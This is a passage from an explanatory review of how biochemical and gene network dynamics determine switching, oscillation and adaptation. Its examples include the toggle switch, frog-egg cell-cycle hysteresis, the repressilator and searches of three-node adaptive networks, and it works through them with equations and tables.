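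The team also tested for a sharp threshold by growing cells carrying the toggle plasmid, pTAK117, at 13 concentrations of IPTG for 17 hours. In cells with the control plasmid, fluorescence rose smoothly with concentration. In the toggle cells, it followed the same curve up to 40 µM and then jumped. Close to the threshold, some cells in the same culture glowed brightly while others stayed dark. The equations predict a single exact threshold, but random variation in gene expression shifts it a little from cell to cell.

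The model that the team fitted to these data has exponents of 2.5 and 1. The gain of each step can approach its exponent but never exceed it, so the loop gain cannot exceed 2.5. This limit still allows a switch, even though one of the two repressors has an exponent of only 1.

pTAK117 took five to six hours to switch on and 35 minutes or less to switch off. Switching on was slower because the cells had to dilute the disabled LacI by growing and dividing, whereas heat switched them off by destroying the other repressor almost at once. A wiring diagram doesn't show this tenfold difference because it draws both repressors' effects as identical barred lines.

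### Hysteresis in frog eggs

Gardner and colleagues chose their parts to make a switch. The natural network that controls cell division in frog eggs was a harder problem, because biologists knew its main interactions but not whether its positive feedback loops had enough gain to act as switches.

The central molecule is Cdc2, an enzyme that drives a cell into mitosis, the stage at which it separates its chromosomes. Cdc2 works only when bound to another protein, cyclin B, which builds up between divisions. An enzyme called Wee1 switches the pair off, and another called Cdc25 switches it back on. Active Cdc2 inhibits Wee1 and activates Cdc25, so the network contains two positive loops, one of mutual inhibition and one of mutual activation. Active Cdc2 also triggers the destruction of cyclin B, which forms a negative loop.

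Novák and Tyson predicted from a mathematical model in 1993 that the positive loops make entry into mitosis a bistable switch. Solomon and others had already shown that an extract of frog eggs enters mitosis only above a certain concentration of cyclin. A single threshold can't establish bistability, although *On the assembly of the mitotic spindle, bistability and hysteresis*, a review, presents that experiment as a demonstration of it. Goldbeter's rival model produced the same threshold through a delayed negative loop, without Wee1 or Cdc25. In that model, the extract would enter and leave mitosis at the same cyclin concentration.

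In *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts*, Sha, Moore and colleagues (2003) measured the cyclin thresholds for entering and leaving mitosis in the same preparation. They added known amounts of a cyclin B that the extract could not destroy, and used a drug, cycloheximide, to stop the extract from making its own. They also added sperm nuclei, whose chromosomes condense in mitosis, to show whether the extract was in mitosis. They gave the drug before mitosis to find the entry threshold. For the exit threshold, they let the extract enter mitosis first and gave the drug an hour after adding the cyclin.

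| Transition | Cyclin B at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Entering mitosis | between 32 and 40 nM |
| Leaving mitosis | between 16 and 24 nM |
| Entering mitosis with uncopied DNA present | between 80 and 100 nM |

At 24 and 32 nM, the extract could stay either in mitosis or out of it, depending on where it had started. This contradicts Goldbeter's version. The extracts in the exit test had an extra hour to make other proteins, including a form of Cdc25, which might have affected the result. Sha and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with protein synthesis stopped at the same time in both tests, and the exit threshold was still two to three times lower than the entry threshold.

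They also tested whether activation slows down near the entry threshold, as it should close to a saddle-node bifurcation. Just past the threshold, the stable state has vanished, but production and removal still almost cancel near where it was, so the network passes through that region slowly. The extract took 60 minutes to enter mitosis at 40 nM of cyclin, 45 minutes at 50 nM, and 30 minutes at 60 nM or more. Solomon's group had reported a constant delay, probably because the slowdown appears only within about 20 nM of the threshold.

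The third row of the table confirmed another prediction of the 1993 model, that uncopied DNA holds a cell back by raising the entry threshold. The model assumed that uncopied DNA acts through an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from Wee1 and Cdc25, but biologists later traced the effect to an enzyme that adds them. When Sha and colleagues represented the newer mechanism in the model by doubling Wee1 and halving Cdc25, the threshold still rose, from 40 to 90 nM. A correct prediction of a threshold is therefore weak evidence for the particular arrows in the model's wiring diagram.

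Pomerening and Ferrell independently confirmed bistability in frog egg extracts at about the same time, as Tyson and colleagues noted in their review. In human cells, the loops through Wee1 and Cdc25 are only part of the explanation. *Two Interlinked Bistable Switches Govern Mitotic Control in Mammalian Cells* used a drug that inhibits the human counterpart of Cdc2 and compared the doses at which cells entered and left mitosis. Blocking Wee1 had only a mild effect on the hysteresis. A second loop runs through the protein Greatwall, which inhibits an enzyme that opposes Cdc2. Removing Greatwall alone shifted both thresholds but left a gap between them, with entry at about 67 nM of the drug and exit at 92 nM. Disabling both loops eliminated the hysteresis, with thresholds of 147 nM for entry and 150 nM for exit.

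There is less evidence from intact organisms. *Spatiotemporal orchestration of mitosis by cyclin-dependent kinase*, a study of fission yeast, reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had directly tested for hysteresis in cyclin-dependent kinase activity in vivo. It adds that under some conditions a cell can cycle stably without hysteresis.

### A switch with no loop in the drawing

A careful reader could find the positive loop in all of these networks. In *Signaling switches and bistability arising from multisite phosphorylation in protein kinase cascades*, Markevich, Hoek and Kholodenko (2004) described a network that can be bistable even though its usual drawing has no feedback loop.

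The protein in this network has two sites for phosphate groups. It is in form A when both sites are empty, B when one is filled, and C when both are. One enzyme, a kinase, turns A into B and B into C. Another, a phosphatase, turns C back into B and B back into A. Each enzyme releases the protein after every step. The usual diagram shows the three forms in a row with arrows in both directions. None of the forms acts on either enzyme.

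The feedback appears when the enzymes are in limited supply. A molecule of A bound to the kinase keeps that kinase from acting on B, so the more A there is, the less free kinase remains to make C. In the same way, C occupies the phosphatase and so slows its own conversion back into A. A and C therefore hinder each other's production, as the two repressing genes do, although neither acts on the other directly.

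Vassena (2026), in *Sequential and distributive dual futile cycle*, writes out the full network, with nine molecular species (including four enzyme-protein complexes) and twelve reactions. The total amounts of kinase, phosphatase and protein each stay constant. A simplified case is enough to see the switch. Suppose that both enzymes are equally abundant but scarce compared with the protein, that they bind all forms equally tightly, and that each carries out its second step four times as fast as its first. In suitable units, the free fraction of kinase is e = 1/(1 + A + B), the free fraction of phosphatase is f = 1/(1 + B + C), and the four rates are:

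- A to B: e·A
- B to C: 4·e·B
- C to B: f·C
- B to A: 4·f·B

If the protein total is 2, there is one steady state, with A and C both at 0.89. If the total is 6, there are two stable states, one with A at 5.33 and C at 0.33 and the other with these values swapped. Between them is an unstable state with both at 2.67. The system changes from one stable state to two at a total of 3. In the state with more C, 60% of the kinase is free but only 15% of the phosphatase is. If the second steps are no faster than the first, this symmetrical version has only one steady state, whatever the protein total.

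The switch requires competition for the enzymes. *Multistationarity in semi-open Phosphorylation-Dephosphorylation Cycles* (2025) proves that a cycle of this kind, with any number of sites, has at most one steady state if both enzymes can flow in and out of the system. The surroundings then replace any enzyme that the protein ties up. The same wiring diagram can describe a switch in a sealed compartment and a graded response in an open one.

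Markevich and colleagues found that the published properties of the enzymes MEK and MKP3 meet the essential requirements for bistability. MEK adds phosphate groups to ERK, a protein that relays growth signals, and MKP3 removes them. The finding rests on a model and measured enzyme properties, so it shows that a switch is plausible at this step, but not that cells use it. It is also consistent with the rule that a network needs a positive loop to have several steady states, because the loop appears when the diagram includes the complexes that the enzymes form with ERK.

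Finding the conditions for a switch is difficult even when the diagram shows every reaction. Cai, Himmelmann and Ostermann (2024), in *Empirically Exploring the Space of Monostationarity in Dual Phosphorylation*, describe it as an open problem to determine which rate constants give this cycle one steady state and which give several. Talabis, Mendoza and Hernandez (2026), in *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems*, explain that theorems about network structure can often prove that some set of rates gives several steady states without identifying those rates or showing that the states are stable. They therefore search by computer, using the results of each round of simulations to decide which rates to try next. For the two-site cycle, this search found substantially more bistable cases than sampling the whole range evenly with the same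 number of trials.

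## When does a negative feedback loop oscillate?

The network that controls division in frog eggs also contains a negative loop, because active Cdc2 triggers the destruction of the cyclin B it needs. In the early embryo, this loop takes part in a cycle that repeats about every 30 minutes. A negative loop pushes a quantity back down whenever it rises. This can hold the quantity steady, which is how textbooks usually present negative feedback, or make it overshoot again and again. The outcome depends on how late and how strong the correction is, and the wiring diagram shows neither.

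van der Vlist, de Vries and Kamenz (2025), in *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators*, compare the problem to a badly behaved tap. Hot water takes a while to arrive, so a person turns the knob too far, gets scalded, and then turns it too far back. If the knob is also loose and does nothing for the first few millimetres, finding the right temperature becomes nearly impossible.

Following Novák and Tyson's review, *Design principles of biochemical oscillators* (2008), biologists usually list four requirements for oscillation: negative feedback, a time delay, enough nonlinearity in the reactions, and a proper balance between the time scales of opposing reactions. A wiring diagram with signs shows whether there is negative feedback. The other three requirements depend mostly on numerical values, and most negative feedback loops don't meet them.

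### Three repressors in a ring

Take three genes in which the first represses the second, the second represses the third, and the third represses the first. Three inhibitions make the loop negative. In the same units as for the pair of repressors in the last section, each protein follows

dx_i/dt = a/(1 + x_(i−1)ⁿ) − x_i

where x_(i−1) is the protein that represses gene i. Time is in units of the average lifetime of a protein. The ring has one steady state, with all three proteins at a level x that satisfies x(1 + xⁿ) = a. The gain of each repression at that level is, as before,

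g = n·xⁿ/(1 + xⁿ)

The steady state loses its stability when a small wave can keep travelling round the ring without dying out. Each repression inverts the wave, which shifts it by half a cycle, so three repressions leave it half a cycle out of step with itself. The wave can keep going only if delays in the ring supply the missing half cycle, or 180°, so each of the three genes must contribute 60°.

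The delay comes from the protein's lifetime, because its level takes time to follow changes in its production. If production varies as a sine wave with angular frequency w, the equation above makes the protein level lag by an angle whose tangent is w. It also shrinks the wave by a factor of √(1 + w²). A lag of 60° requires w = √3, and at that frequency the wave shrinks by half at each gene. Repression exactly offsets this loss if g = 2, so the wave keeps its size. The wave dies away if g is lower and grows if g is higher.

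The standard calculation gives the same threshold and also the speed of the change. Let δ_i be protein i's small distance from the steady state. Then

dδ_i/dt = −δ_i − g·δ_(i−1)

and the waves in the ring grow at a rate of g/2 − 1 per unit of time, with angular frequency (√3/2)·g. *Technical Appendix 10b*, part of an online course on gene circuits, sets out the general rule. A steady state is stable if every such growth rate is negative, and it lies at a bifurcation if one of them is zero and the rest are negative.

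With n = 3, g reaches 2 when x³ = 2, where x is about 1.26 and a is about 3.78. With n = 2, g is 2x²/(1 + x²), which is below 2 for every x, so the ring settles no matter how strong the promoters are.

| n | a | Steady level x | Gain g | Size of a small wave after one cycle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 28% smaller | settles |
| 3 | 5 | 1.38 | 2.17 | 33% larger | oscillates |
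| 2 | 5 | 1.52 | 1.39 | 79% smaller | settles |
| 2 | 100 | 4.57 | 1.91 | 16% smaller | settles |

All four rows have the same wiring diagram. The ring in the first row would overshoot several times before settling, so someone who watched it for only a cycle or two could mistake it for an oscillator.

### The Hopf bifurcation and the limit cycle

As a passes 3.78, the ring's single steady state stays where expected but becomes unstable, and small oscillations around it begin to grow. This change is called a Hopf bifurcation. In a toggle switch, by contrast, steady states appear or vanish when the switch crosses its threshold.

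The growth has to stop, because production can't fall below zero or rise above a. During large swings, each repressor is at times too scarce to matter and at times so plentiful that the next gene is already off, so its average effect weakens. The swings settle at the size where the average gain just offsets the losses. The resulting repeating path is called a limit cycle. The ring reaches it from any starting point except those that lead exactly to the steady state, such as three equal protein levels. A disturbance may shift the timing of the peaks, but the size and period of the swings recover.

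Not every oscillation returns to its original size after a disturbance. According to van der Vlist and colleagues, Goodwin, who built some of the earliest models of biological oscillators, began with a two-variable model in which the size of the swings depended on the starting values. A disturbance permanently changed their size, which does not usually happen in biological rhythms.

In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, the simplest kind, the limit cycle starts with almost no amplitude and grows as the parameter moves further past the threshold. The period hardly changes from its starting value, which for the ring is 2π/√3, or about 3.6, protein lifetimes. In a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, large oscillations can appear abruptly instead.

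### The same ring with messenger RNA

The equations above go straight from repressor to protein. Suppose each gene first makes messenger RNA, with level m_i, and the cell then makes protein from it:

dm_i/dt = a/(1 + x_(i−1)ⁿ) − m_i

dx_i/dt = m_i − x_i

Here the mRNA and the protein have equal lifetimes. The steady state and the gain of each repression are the same as before, but each gene now has two stages that share the 60° of lag, so each stage needs to supply only 30°. The required frequency falls to 1/√3. At that frequency each stage keeps 0.87 of the wave's amplitude and the two together keep three quarters, so the threshold gain per gene drops from 2 to 4/3.

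With n = 2, the gain reaches 4/3 when x² = 2, so the threshold is a = 3√2, or about 4.24. With n = 3, the threshold falls from 3.78 to 1.67.

| n | a | Protein only | With mRNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | settles | settles |
| 2 | 5 | settles | oscillates |
| 3 | 3 | settles | oscillates |
| 3 | 5 | oscillates | oscillates |

The usual drawing of either model has three nodes and three barred lines. A biologist who chose the wrong model would get the middle two rows wrong, even if they knew n, a and every steady level. A drawing with six nodes would remove this ambiguity but would still not show lifetimes.

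### How delay lowers the gain a loop needs

The same reasoning applies to any negative loop whose stages have equal lifetimes. For the loop to oscillate, its stages must together add 180° of lag, and the loss at each stage determines how much gain the loop needs.

| Loop | Stages | Lag per stage | Loop gain needed | Hill exponent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one self-repressing gene | 3 | 60° | 8 | above 8 |
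| one self-repressing gene | 10 | 18° | 1.65 | above 1.65 |
| three repressors, protein only | 3 | 60° | 8 | above 2 |
| three repressors with mRNA | 6 | 30° | 2.37 | above 1.33 |
| five repressors, protein only | 5 | 36° | 2.89 | above 1.24 |

The first row is Goodwin's later, three-variable model, in which mRNA makes an enzyme, the enzyme makes a small molecule, and that molecule represses the gene. Only one step is nonlinear, so that step has to provide the whole gain of 8, which requires an exponent above 8. Van der Vlist and colleagues describe such an exponent as perhaps unrealistic for a living system. In a ring of three repressors, each repressor needs a gain of only 2.

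The table leaves out loops with one or two stages because a single stage always lags by less than 90°. Two stages together therefore approach 180° only for infinitely fast waves, which they damp out completely. This matches Tyson and Novák's simulations of small networks, in which a two-part negative loop damped its input signal. They list the three-part negative loop as an oscillator. A textbook chapter, *Longer negative feedback networks*, suggests adding a third variable without adding a gene by counting the protein in the cytoplasm separately from the protein in the nucleus.

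*Uses, simplifications, and elaborations of negative feedback oscillators*, from the same online course, examines a single self-repressing gene with any number of intermediate steps between the mRNA and the working protein. These steps represent processes such as folding, pairing up and transport into the nucleus. Even making the protein chain can take more than a minute for a large protein in *E. coli*, which adds about 15 amino acids per second.

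A modeller can also put the delay in directly. Let a single gene repress itself through the level that its protein had a time τ ago:

dx/dt = a/(1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − x

With n = 3 and a = 5, this gene settles if τ is below about 1.06 protein lifetimes and oscillates if τ is above that. Both cases have the same wiring diagram, one gene with a barred line back to itself.

There is good evidence that cells depend on delays of this kind. In vertebrate embryos, the gene Hes7 represses itself and helps time the formation of body segments. Van der Vlist and colleagues cite work showing that its oscillations need the delay from splicing, the step in which the cell cuts unused stretches out of the RNA. Synthetic biologists have used the same effect to build a self-repressing oscillator in which the length of those stretches sets the delay. The usual drawing of either circuit has no arrow for splicing.

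### Nonlinearity and balanced time scales

In every row of the table, the loop gain must exceed 1 for the loop to oscillate. Repression with an exponent of 1 always has a gain below 1, so a single repressed step needs an exponent above 1, however long the delay is. *Network switches and their role in circadian clocks* (del Olmo, Legewie and colleagues, 2024) reviews how daily clocks obtain steep responses. The sources include proteins that bind together, proteins that need several phosphate groups, and molecules that soak up others until they run out.

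The requirement for balanced time scales is easiest to see by changing one lifetime in the protein-only ring. Multiply the whole rate equation for gene i by a number d_i, which speeds up its production and removal equally and leaves the steady state alone. The loop gain needed for oscillation becomes

(d1 + d2 + d3)·(1/d1 + 1/d2 + 1/d3) − 1

When the three speeds are equal, the required loop gain is 9 − 1 = 8, as before. If one gene is ten times faster than the others, it rises to 24.2. The fast protein follows its production almost at once, so the other two must lag more, which reduces the wave's amplitude more. With n = 3, the promoter strength a needed for oscillation rises from 3.78 to about 84. Speeds of 1, 10 and 100 would require a loop gain of 122, but three repressors with n = 3 cannot exceed 27, so that ring cannot oscillate.

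Hori and Murray, in *Engineering principles of synthetic biochemical oscillators with negative cyclic feedback*, likewise advise designers of a broader class of gene rings to choose genes with similar kinetics. They also note that for these rings, the stability of the single steady state is enough to determine where oscillations occur, which justifies the use of small waves above.

### The repressilator

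In 2000, Elowitz and Leibler built a ring of three repressors in *E. coli* and called it the repressilator. LacI represses the tetR gene, TetR represses cI, and CI represses lacI. None of the three is part of a natural biological clock. A second plasmid carried a gene for green fluorescent protein that TetR represses, so the cells' fluorescence rose and fell with the state of the ring.

They began with equations much like the six above, plus a term for leakage, the small amount of mRNA that a gene makes even when fully repressed. They didn't know the real parameter values, and they used the model to learn which changes would make oscillation more likely, not to predict the circuit's exact behaviour. In the model, strong promoters, efficient production of protein, little leakage, steep repression, and similar lifetimes for protein and mRNA all favoured oscillation.

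Getting proteins to decay about as fast as mRNA was a problem, because mRNA in *E. coli* has a half-life of about two minutes while many proteins last far longer. Elowitz and Leibler attached a short tag to each repressor that marks it for destruction. In earlier work, the tag had cut the half-life of part of the CI protein from more than 60 minutes to about four. In the model with n = 2 and no leakage, a ring whose proteins last thirty times as long as its mRNA oscillates only if a exceeds about 43. If the proteins last only twice as long as the mRNA, the threshold is about 4.7. The team also used strong, tightly controlled promoters.

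After a pulse of IPTG synchronized the cells, a whole culture of these bacteria appeared to show only a single damped oscillation. The cells have no obvious way to stay synchronized, so their average can stop oscillating while each cell continues. Elowitz and Leibler therefore followed single cells under a microscope as they grew into small colonies, tracking at least 100 lines of descent in each of three colonies.

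At least 40% of the cells oscillated in each colony. The time between peaks averaged 160 minutes, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so daughter cells inherited their place in the cycle. After a division, the similarity between sister cells fell by half in about 95 minutes. The regular oscillations did not appear when the researchers disrupted the ring with IPTG, or when they left it out and kept only the fluorescent gene.

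Up to 60% of the cells showed no detectable rhythm, although they carried the same ring. Random variation may explain much of the difference. When Elowitz and Leibler simulated individual molecules instead of smooth concentrations, the oscillations lost their regularity after about two periods. The count is also rough, because the colonies stopped growing after about ten hours, which gave the test for rhythm fewer than four average periods of data.

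The experiment is strong evidence that the equations identify the right parameters to adjust, but it does not show that short protein lifetimes are essential. *Light-driven synchronization of optogenetic clocks* describes a later version, repressilator 2.0, in which proteins disappear only through dilution as the cells grow. This version oscillates more slowly but much more regularly. Its behavior is compatible with the theory because long protein lifetimes raise the threshold for a, but still allow oscillation if the promoters are strong and the repression is steep enough.

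### Oscillators rebuilt outside cells

A circuit inside a bacterium might oscillate because of something in the cell that the diagram leaves out. The repressilator stopped when its hosts stopped growing, so it depended on them in some way. Van der Vlist and colleagues review a more direct test, rebuilding an oscillator outside the cell from known parts. If it still oscillates, those parts and the conditions in the vessel are sufficient for oscillation.

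The daily clock of cyanobacteria is a well-known example of a negative feedback loop that oscillates. Its three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, keep up a rhythm of about 24 hours when purified, without any genes switching on or off. KaiA helps KaiC gain phosphate groups. One of the resulting forms of KaiC then joins with KaiB to block KaiA, which completes the loop.

Gene circuits are harder to rebuild. *Regulatory Components for Bacterial Cell-Free Systems Engineering*, a review, reports that researchers have run the original three-repressor ring in a cell-free mixture, along with other three-gene rings and the first five-gene ring. An ordinary sealed reaction was unsuitable because sustained oscillations required a continuous supply of fresh material and continuous dilution. In the equations above, dilution is part of the removal term −x_i. Without removal, accumulated repressor stays and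 keeps its target genes off, although the barred lines in the wiring diagram are the same with or without dilution.

### Frog extracts without their positive feedback

Pomerening, Kim and Ferrell (2005) asked whether the rhythm in frog eggs needs the two positive loops through Wee1 and Cdc25. They gave egg extracts a mutant Cdc2 that lacks the sites where Wee1 attaches inhibiting phosphate groups. Cdc25 then has none of these groups to remove, so the mutant bypasses both positive loops but leaves cyclin destruction in place.

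Cdc2 activity still rose and fell, but faster and less abruptly, and the swings died away. The extracts also had trouble leaving mitosis and copying DNA. The damping is unlikely to be the averaging effect seen in cultures of the repressilator, because an extract contains no separate cells to drift out of step. The negative loop in the extract probably had too little gain or delay to sustain a rhythm by itself, though it might have done so with other parameter values.

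### Why combined loops give tunable rhythms

Swain Lab's lecture slides, *Relaxation oscillators are selected for their robustness*, reproduce much of a paper by Tsai and colleagues (2008) on what positive feedback adds. Tsai and colleagues varied the rate of cyclin production in a model of the frog cell cycle and plotted the size of the swings against their frequency. Without positive feedback, the model oscillated over a narrow range of frequencies, and the swings shrank towards both ends. With strong positive feedback, the frequency varied widely while the size stayed nearly constant.

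The combined network oscillates because it moves around the hysteresis loop of its switch. Cyclin builds up slowly while Cdc2 activity stays low, until the low state disappears and the activity jumps. High activity then turns on cyclin destruction, and cyclin falls until the high state disappears and the activity drops. The gap between the two states sets the size of the swing, and how fast cyclin builds up and falls sets the frequency. Oscillators that work this way are called relaxation oscillators. This description is idealised for frog eggs, because cyclin destruction there is not slow compared with the other reactions, and the model's path overshoots the hysteresis loop.

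A rhythm of this kind suits a heart, which must beat faster during exercise without beating more weakly. Its use is less obvious in a daily clock, whose frequency should stay fixed, yet many daily clocks also contain positive feedback. Tsai and colleagues therefore tested whether positive feedback makes oscillation easier to obtain. They drew random parameters for a three-part negative loop, and for versions with one extra loop, until they had 500 parameter sets that made each circuit oscillate.

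| Network | Parameter sets that oscillated |
|---|---|
| negative loop only | 0.36% |
| with weak positive feedback | 2.1% |
| with strong positive feedback | 5.1% |
| with a weak second negative loop | 0.19% |
| with a strong second negative loop | 0.086% |

Strong positive feedback made oscillation about 14 times as common, and a second negative loop made it rarer, though the exact percentages depend on the parameter ranges sampled. Someone reading the diagrams might have expected more negative feedback to make oscillation more common. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the short extra loop steadies the first protein, which keeps changes from passing on. In all five cases, about 95% or more of the parameter sets did not produce oscillations, so the presence of a negative loop was a poor guide to whether a given network would oscillate.

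The evidence for tunability is more mixed. For each oscillating set, the team varied one rate constant and divided the highest frequency by the lowest. The average ratio was 1.6 for the negative loop alone and 370 with weak positive feedback. But the medians were 1.6 and 2.2, so a minority of extremely tunable networks accounts for most of the difference in the averages. With strong positive feedback, the median was 3.3. Positive feedback makes a widely tunable rhythm possible, but it makes a typical network only moderately more tunable.

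Ananthasubramaniam and Herzel (2014), in *Positive Feedback Promotes Oscillations in Negative Feedback Loops*, added positive feedback to Goodwin's three-variable loop and found that the loop could then oscillate with a lower Hill exponent. The benefit was greatest when the feedback acted on the shortest-lived component. A molecule that promotes its own production offsets part of its removal, so it responds more slowly and its time scale moves closer to those of the other two components.

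### A negative loop missing from the drawing

The two-site phosphorylation cycle from the last section can be a switch even though its usual drawing has no feedback. It cannot oscillate by itself. Marrone, Sepulchre and Ventura (2023), in *A nested bistable module within a negative feedback loop ensures different types of oscillations*, studied a slightly larger network in which the kinase can also turn on and off. This network can oscillate, although its drawing shows no negative loop either.

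The loop arises because a kinase molecule cannot be turned off while it is bound to the protein. As active kinase accumulates, it converts more of the protein to the form with both phosphate groups, which does not bind the kinase. The released kinase can then be turned off, so the amount of active kinase falls.

Marrone and colleagues then changed how fast the kinase turns on and off, without changing the network's wiring diagram. When the kinase was slow compared with the phosphorylation cycle, the network behaved as a relaxation oscillator, with large, slow swings that followed the hysteresis loop of the switch. When the kinase was faster, the swings became small, smooth and quick, and their frequency stayed within a narrow range, as in a loop with negative feedback alone.

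## When does a network adapt to a lasting signal?

A negative feedback loop can also let a network respond to a lasting change in its surroundings and then return to its earlier level. Biologists call this adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (Singhania and Tyson, 2023) gives the example of perfume released into a room. People smell it at once and stop noticing it after a few minutes, although a newcomer can still smell it. Adaptation is perfect if the response returns exactly to its earlier level. Some networks, including the simplest example of adaptation, adapt without any feedback loop.

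### The sniffer

Tyson and colleagues named this network the sniffer, after the sense of smell. A signal S raises the production of a response R. It also raises the production of another molecule, X, which speeds up the removal of R. With the parameters they chose, the rate equations are

dR/dt = 2S − 2X·R

dX/dt = S − X

At steady state X equals S, so R equals 1 whatever the signal. If S doubles from 1 to 2, the production of R doubles immediately, but X rises gradually. R climbs to about 1.42 after half a time unit, then falls back to 1 as X approaches 2. If X responded ten times as fast, R would reach only 1.12 before returning to 1.

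R also adapts with rate constants other than 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the four constants are k1 to k4, in order of appearance, R settles at k1·k4/(k2·k3), which doesn't depend on S. A reader could easily conclude that the wiring diagram guarantees adaptation.

Now let the cell also make X at a constant rate of 0.5:

dX/dt = 0.5 + S − X

X settles at S + 0.5, and R settles at S/(S + 0.5), which is 0.67 for S = 1 and 0.80 for S = 2. R therefore stays 20% higher for as long as S stays at 2. S still activates R and X, and X still opposes R, so the arrows are unchanged. Constant production of this kind is common in cells, and the leakage in the repressilator was one example.

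How far the network falls short of perfect adaptation depends on the size of the leak. At a leak rate of 0.05, doubling the signal permanently raises R by only 2.4%. Singhania and Tyson suggest that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them.

The sniffer's adaptation also depends on the form of its equations. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Hirono, Gupta and Khammash, 2023) points out that the sniffer adapts because S enters both equations in direct proportion. If the production of X rose with S² instead, R would settle at a level proportional to 1/S, so doubling the signal would halve the response.

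### Feedforward loops and integral feedback

In the sniffer, the signal reaches the response by two routes with opposite effects, which is called an incoherent feedforward loop. The main alternative is integral feedback, which engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) works out what each mechanism requires in a network of three enzymes. Enzyme A receives the input, B regulates, and C gives the output. Each letter also stands for the active fraction of its enzyme.

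In their example of integral feedback, C activates B, and B inactivates C. The rate equation for B is

dB/dt = kCB·C·(1 − B)/(1 − B + KCB) − F·k'·B/(B + K')

F is the constant amount of a background enzyme that switches B off. KCB and K' are Michaelis constants, the amounts of material at which an enzyme works at half its full speed. With far more material, the enzyme is saturated and works at nearly full speed whatever the exact amount. With far less, the enzyme is in its linear range, and its speed is proportional to the amount.

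If both enzymes acting on B are saturated, the two fractions in the equation are close to 1, which leaves

dB/dt = kCB·C − F·k' = kCB·(C − C*), where C* = F·k'/kCB

B rises while C is above C* and falls while C is below it, so the network can reach a steady state only when C equals C*. C* does not depend on the input. B adds up the difference between the output, C, and its target, C*, over time, which is why the mechanism is called integral feedback.

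How well this works depends on how close the enzymes are to saturation. In an example, kCB = 1 and F·k' = 0.5, so C* is 0.5. Both Michaelis constants equal K, and a stronger input moves B from 0.3 to 0.6.

| K | Output C before | Output C after | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.491 | 0.504 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.429 | 0.536 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.656 | 134% |

The negative loop is present in all three rows, but only the network in the top row comes close to adapting.

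In the example of an incoherent feedforward loop, A activates both B and C, and B inactivates C. The rate equation for B is the same as before except that A takes the place of C:

dB/dt = kAB·A·(1 − B)/(1 − B + KAB) − F·k'·B/(B + K')

This time the enzyme that activates B must be saturated and the background enzyme that inactivates it must be in its linear range. B then settles at A·kAB·K'/(F·k'), which is proportional to A. A stronger input raises the activation and the inactivation of C by the same factor, so C returns to its earlier level.

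The background enzyme must therefore be saturated for integral feedback and far from saturated for the feedforward loop. Ma and colleagues did not count its action as an arrow in their diagrams.

### A search through 16,038 diagrams

Ma and colleagues then looked for any other way three enzymes could adapt. They simulated the same 16,038 three-node diagrams that Chakraborty and colleagues later used, each with 10,000 random parameter sets, for a total of about 160 million circuits.

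Each simulation raised the input by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6. The team scored the output on two measures:

- Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. It had to exceed 1, so the output had to change by more than 20%.
- Precision is the relative change in the input divided by the lasting relative change in the output. It had to exceed 10, so the output had to settle within 2% of its starting level.

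About 0.01% of the circuits met both criteria. Ma and colleagues counted a diagram as robustly adaptive if more than 10 of its 10,000 parameter sets met them, and 395 diagrams qualified.

| Diagrams containing | Number | Robustly adaptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a negative loop only | 8,478 | 166 | 2.0% |
| an incoherent feedforward loop only | 324 | 6 | 1.9% |
| both | 2,592 | 223 | 8.6% |
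| neither | 4,644 | 0 | 0% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that one of the two structures is necessary. But only 389 of the 11,070 diagrams with a negative loop (3.5%) adapted robustly, so predicting adaptation from a negative loop would usually be wrong.

Part of the reason is that the loop has to run through B. A loop from the output directly back to the input node did not work, and none of the 81 two-node networks adapted. The simplest networks that could adapt were eleven with three arrows each.

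Even a suitable wiring diagram rarely produced adaptation. The example designs in Ma and colleagues' table adapted with only 5 to 133 of the 10,000 parameter sets. Adding more negative loops through B made adaptation more common, whereas adding a second negative loop to Tsai and colleagues' oscillators made oscillation rarer.

These percentages depend on how the team sampled parameters. They drew Michaelis constants evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 100, so only about 4% of draws would put two given constants below 0.01, the range in which the worked example above nearly adapts. Evolution does not draw parameters at random, so adaptation could still be common in real networks with these diagrams.

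Whether a network counts as adaptive also depends on the criteria. In the sniffer's equations, R never rises by a larger percentage than S, so its sensitivity is always below 1. When S steps from 0.5 to 0.6, R rises by about 7% and then returns exactly to 1. The sniffer adapts perfectly but would fail this test because its response is too small.

In *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, a commentary published with the study, Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009) raised a more basic limitation. The search had covered less than 4% of the parameter space, and the accompanying mathematics dealt only with small disturbances, so the study could have missed a third mechanism.

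### Gene networks follow different rules

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation*, repeated the search with gene regulation in place of enzymes. With an AND rule at every gene, 425 of the 16,038 diagrams adapted. Of these, 219 contained an incoherent feedforward loop, and the other 206 had a negative loop but no incoherent feedforward loop. The enzyme search had found the same two basic structures, but the detailed requirements differed.

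In the model, each protein disappears at a rate proportional to its own amount, so its removal cannot be saturated. A simple negative loop then no longer gives integral feedback, because the rate of change of B always depends on B. Shi and colleagues found that the loop can still adapt if B also activates its own gene, with a Hill exponent of 1 and at levels far below the threshold. Production is then proportional to B as well:

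dB/dt = B·G(C) − B/τ = B·(G(C) − 1/τ)

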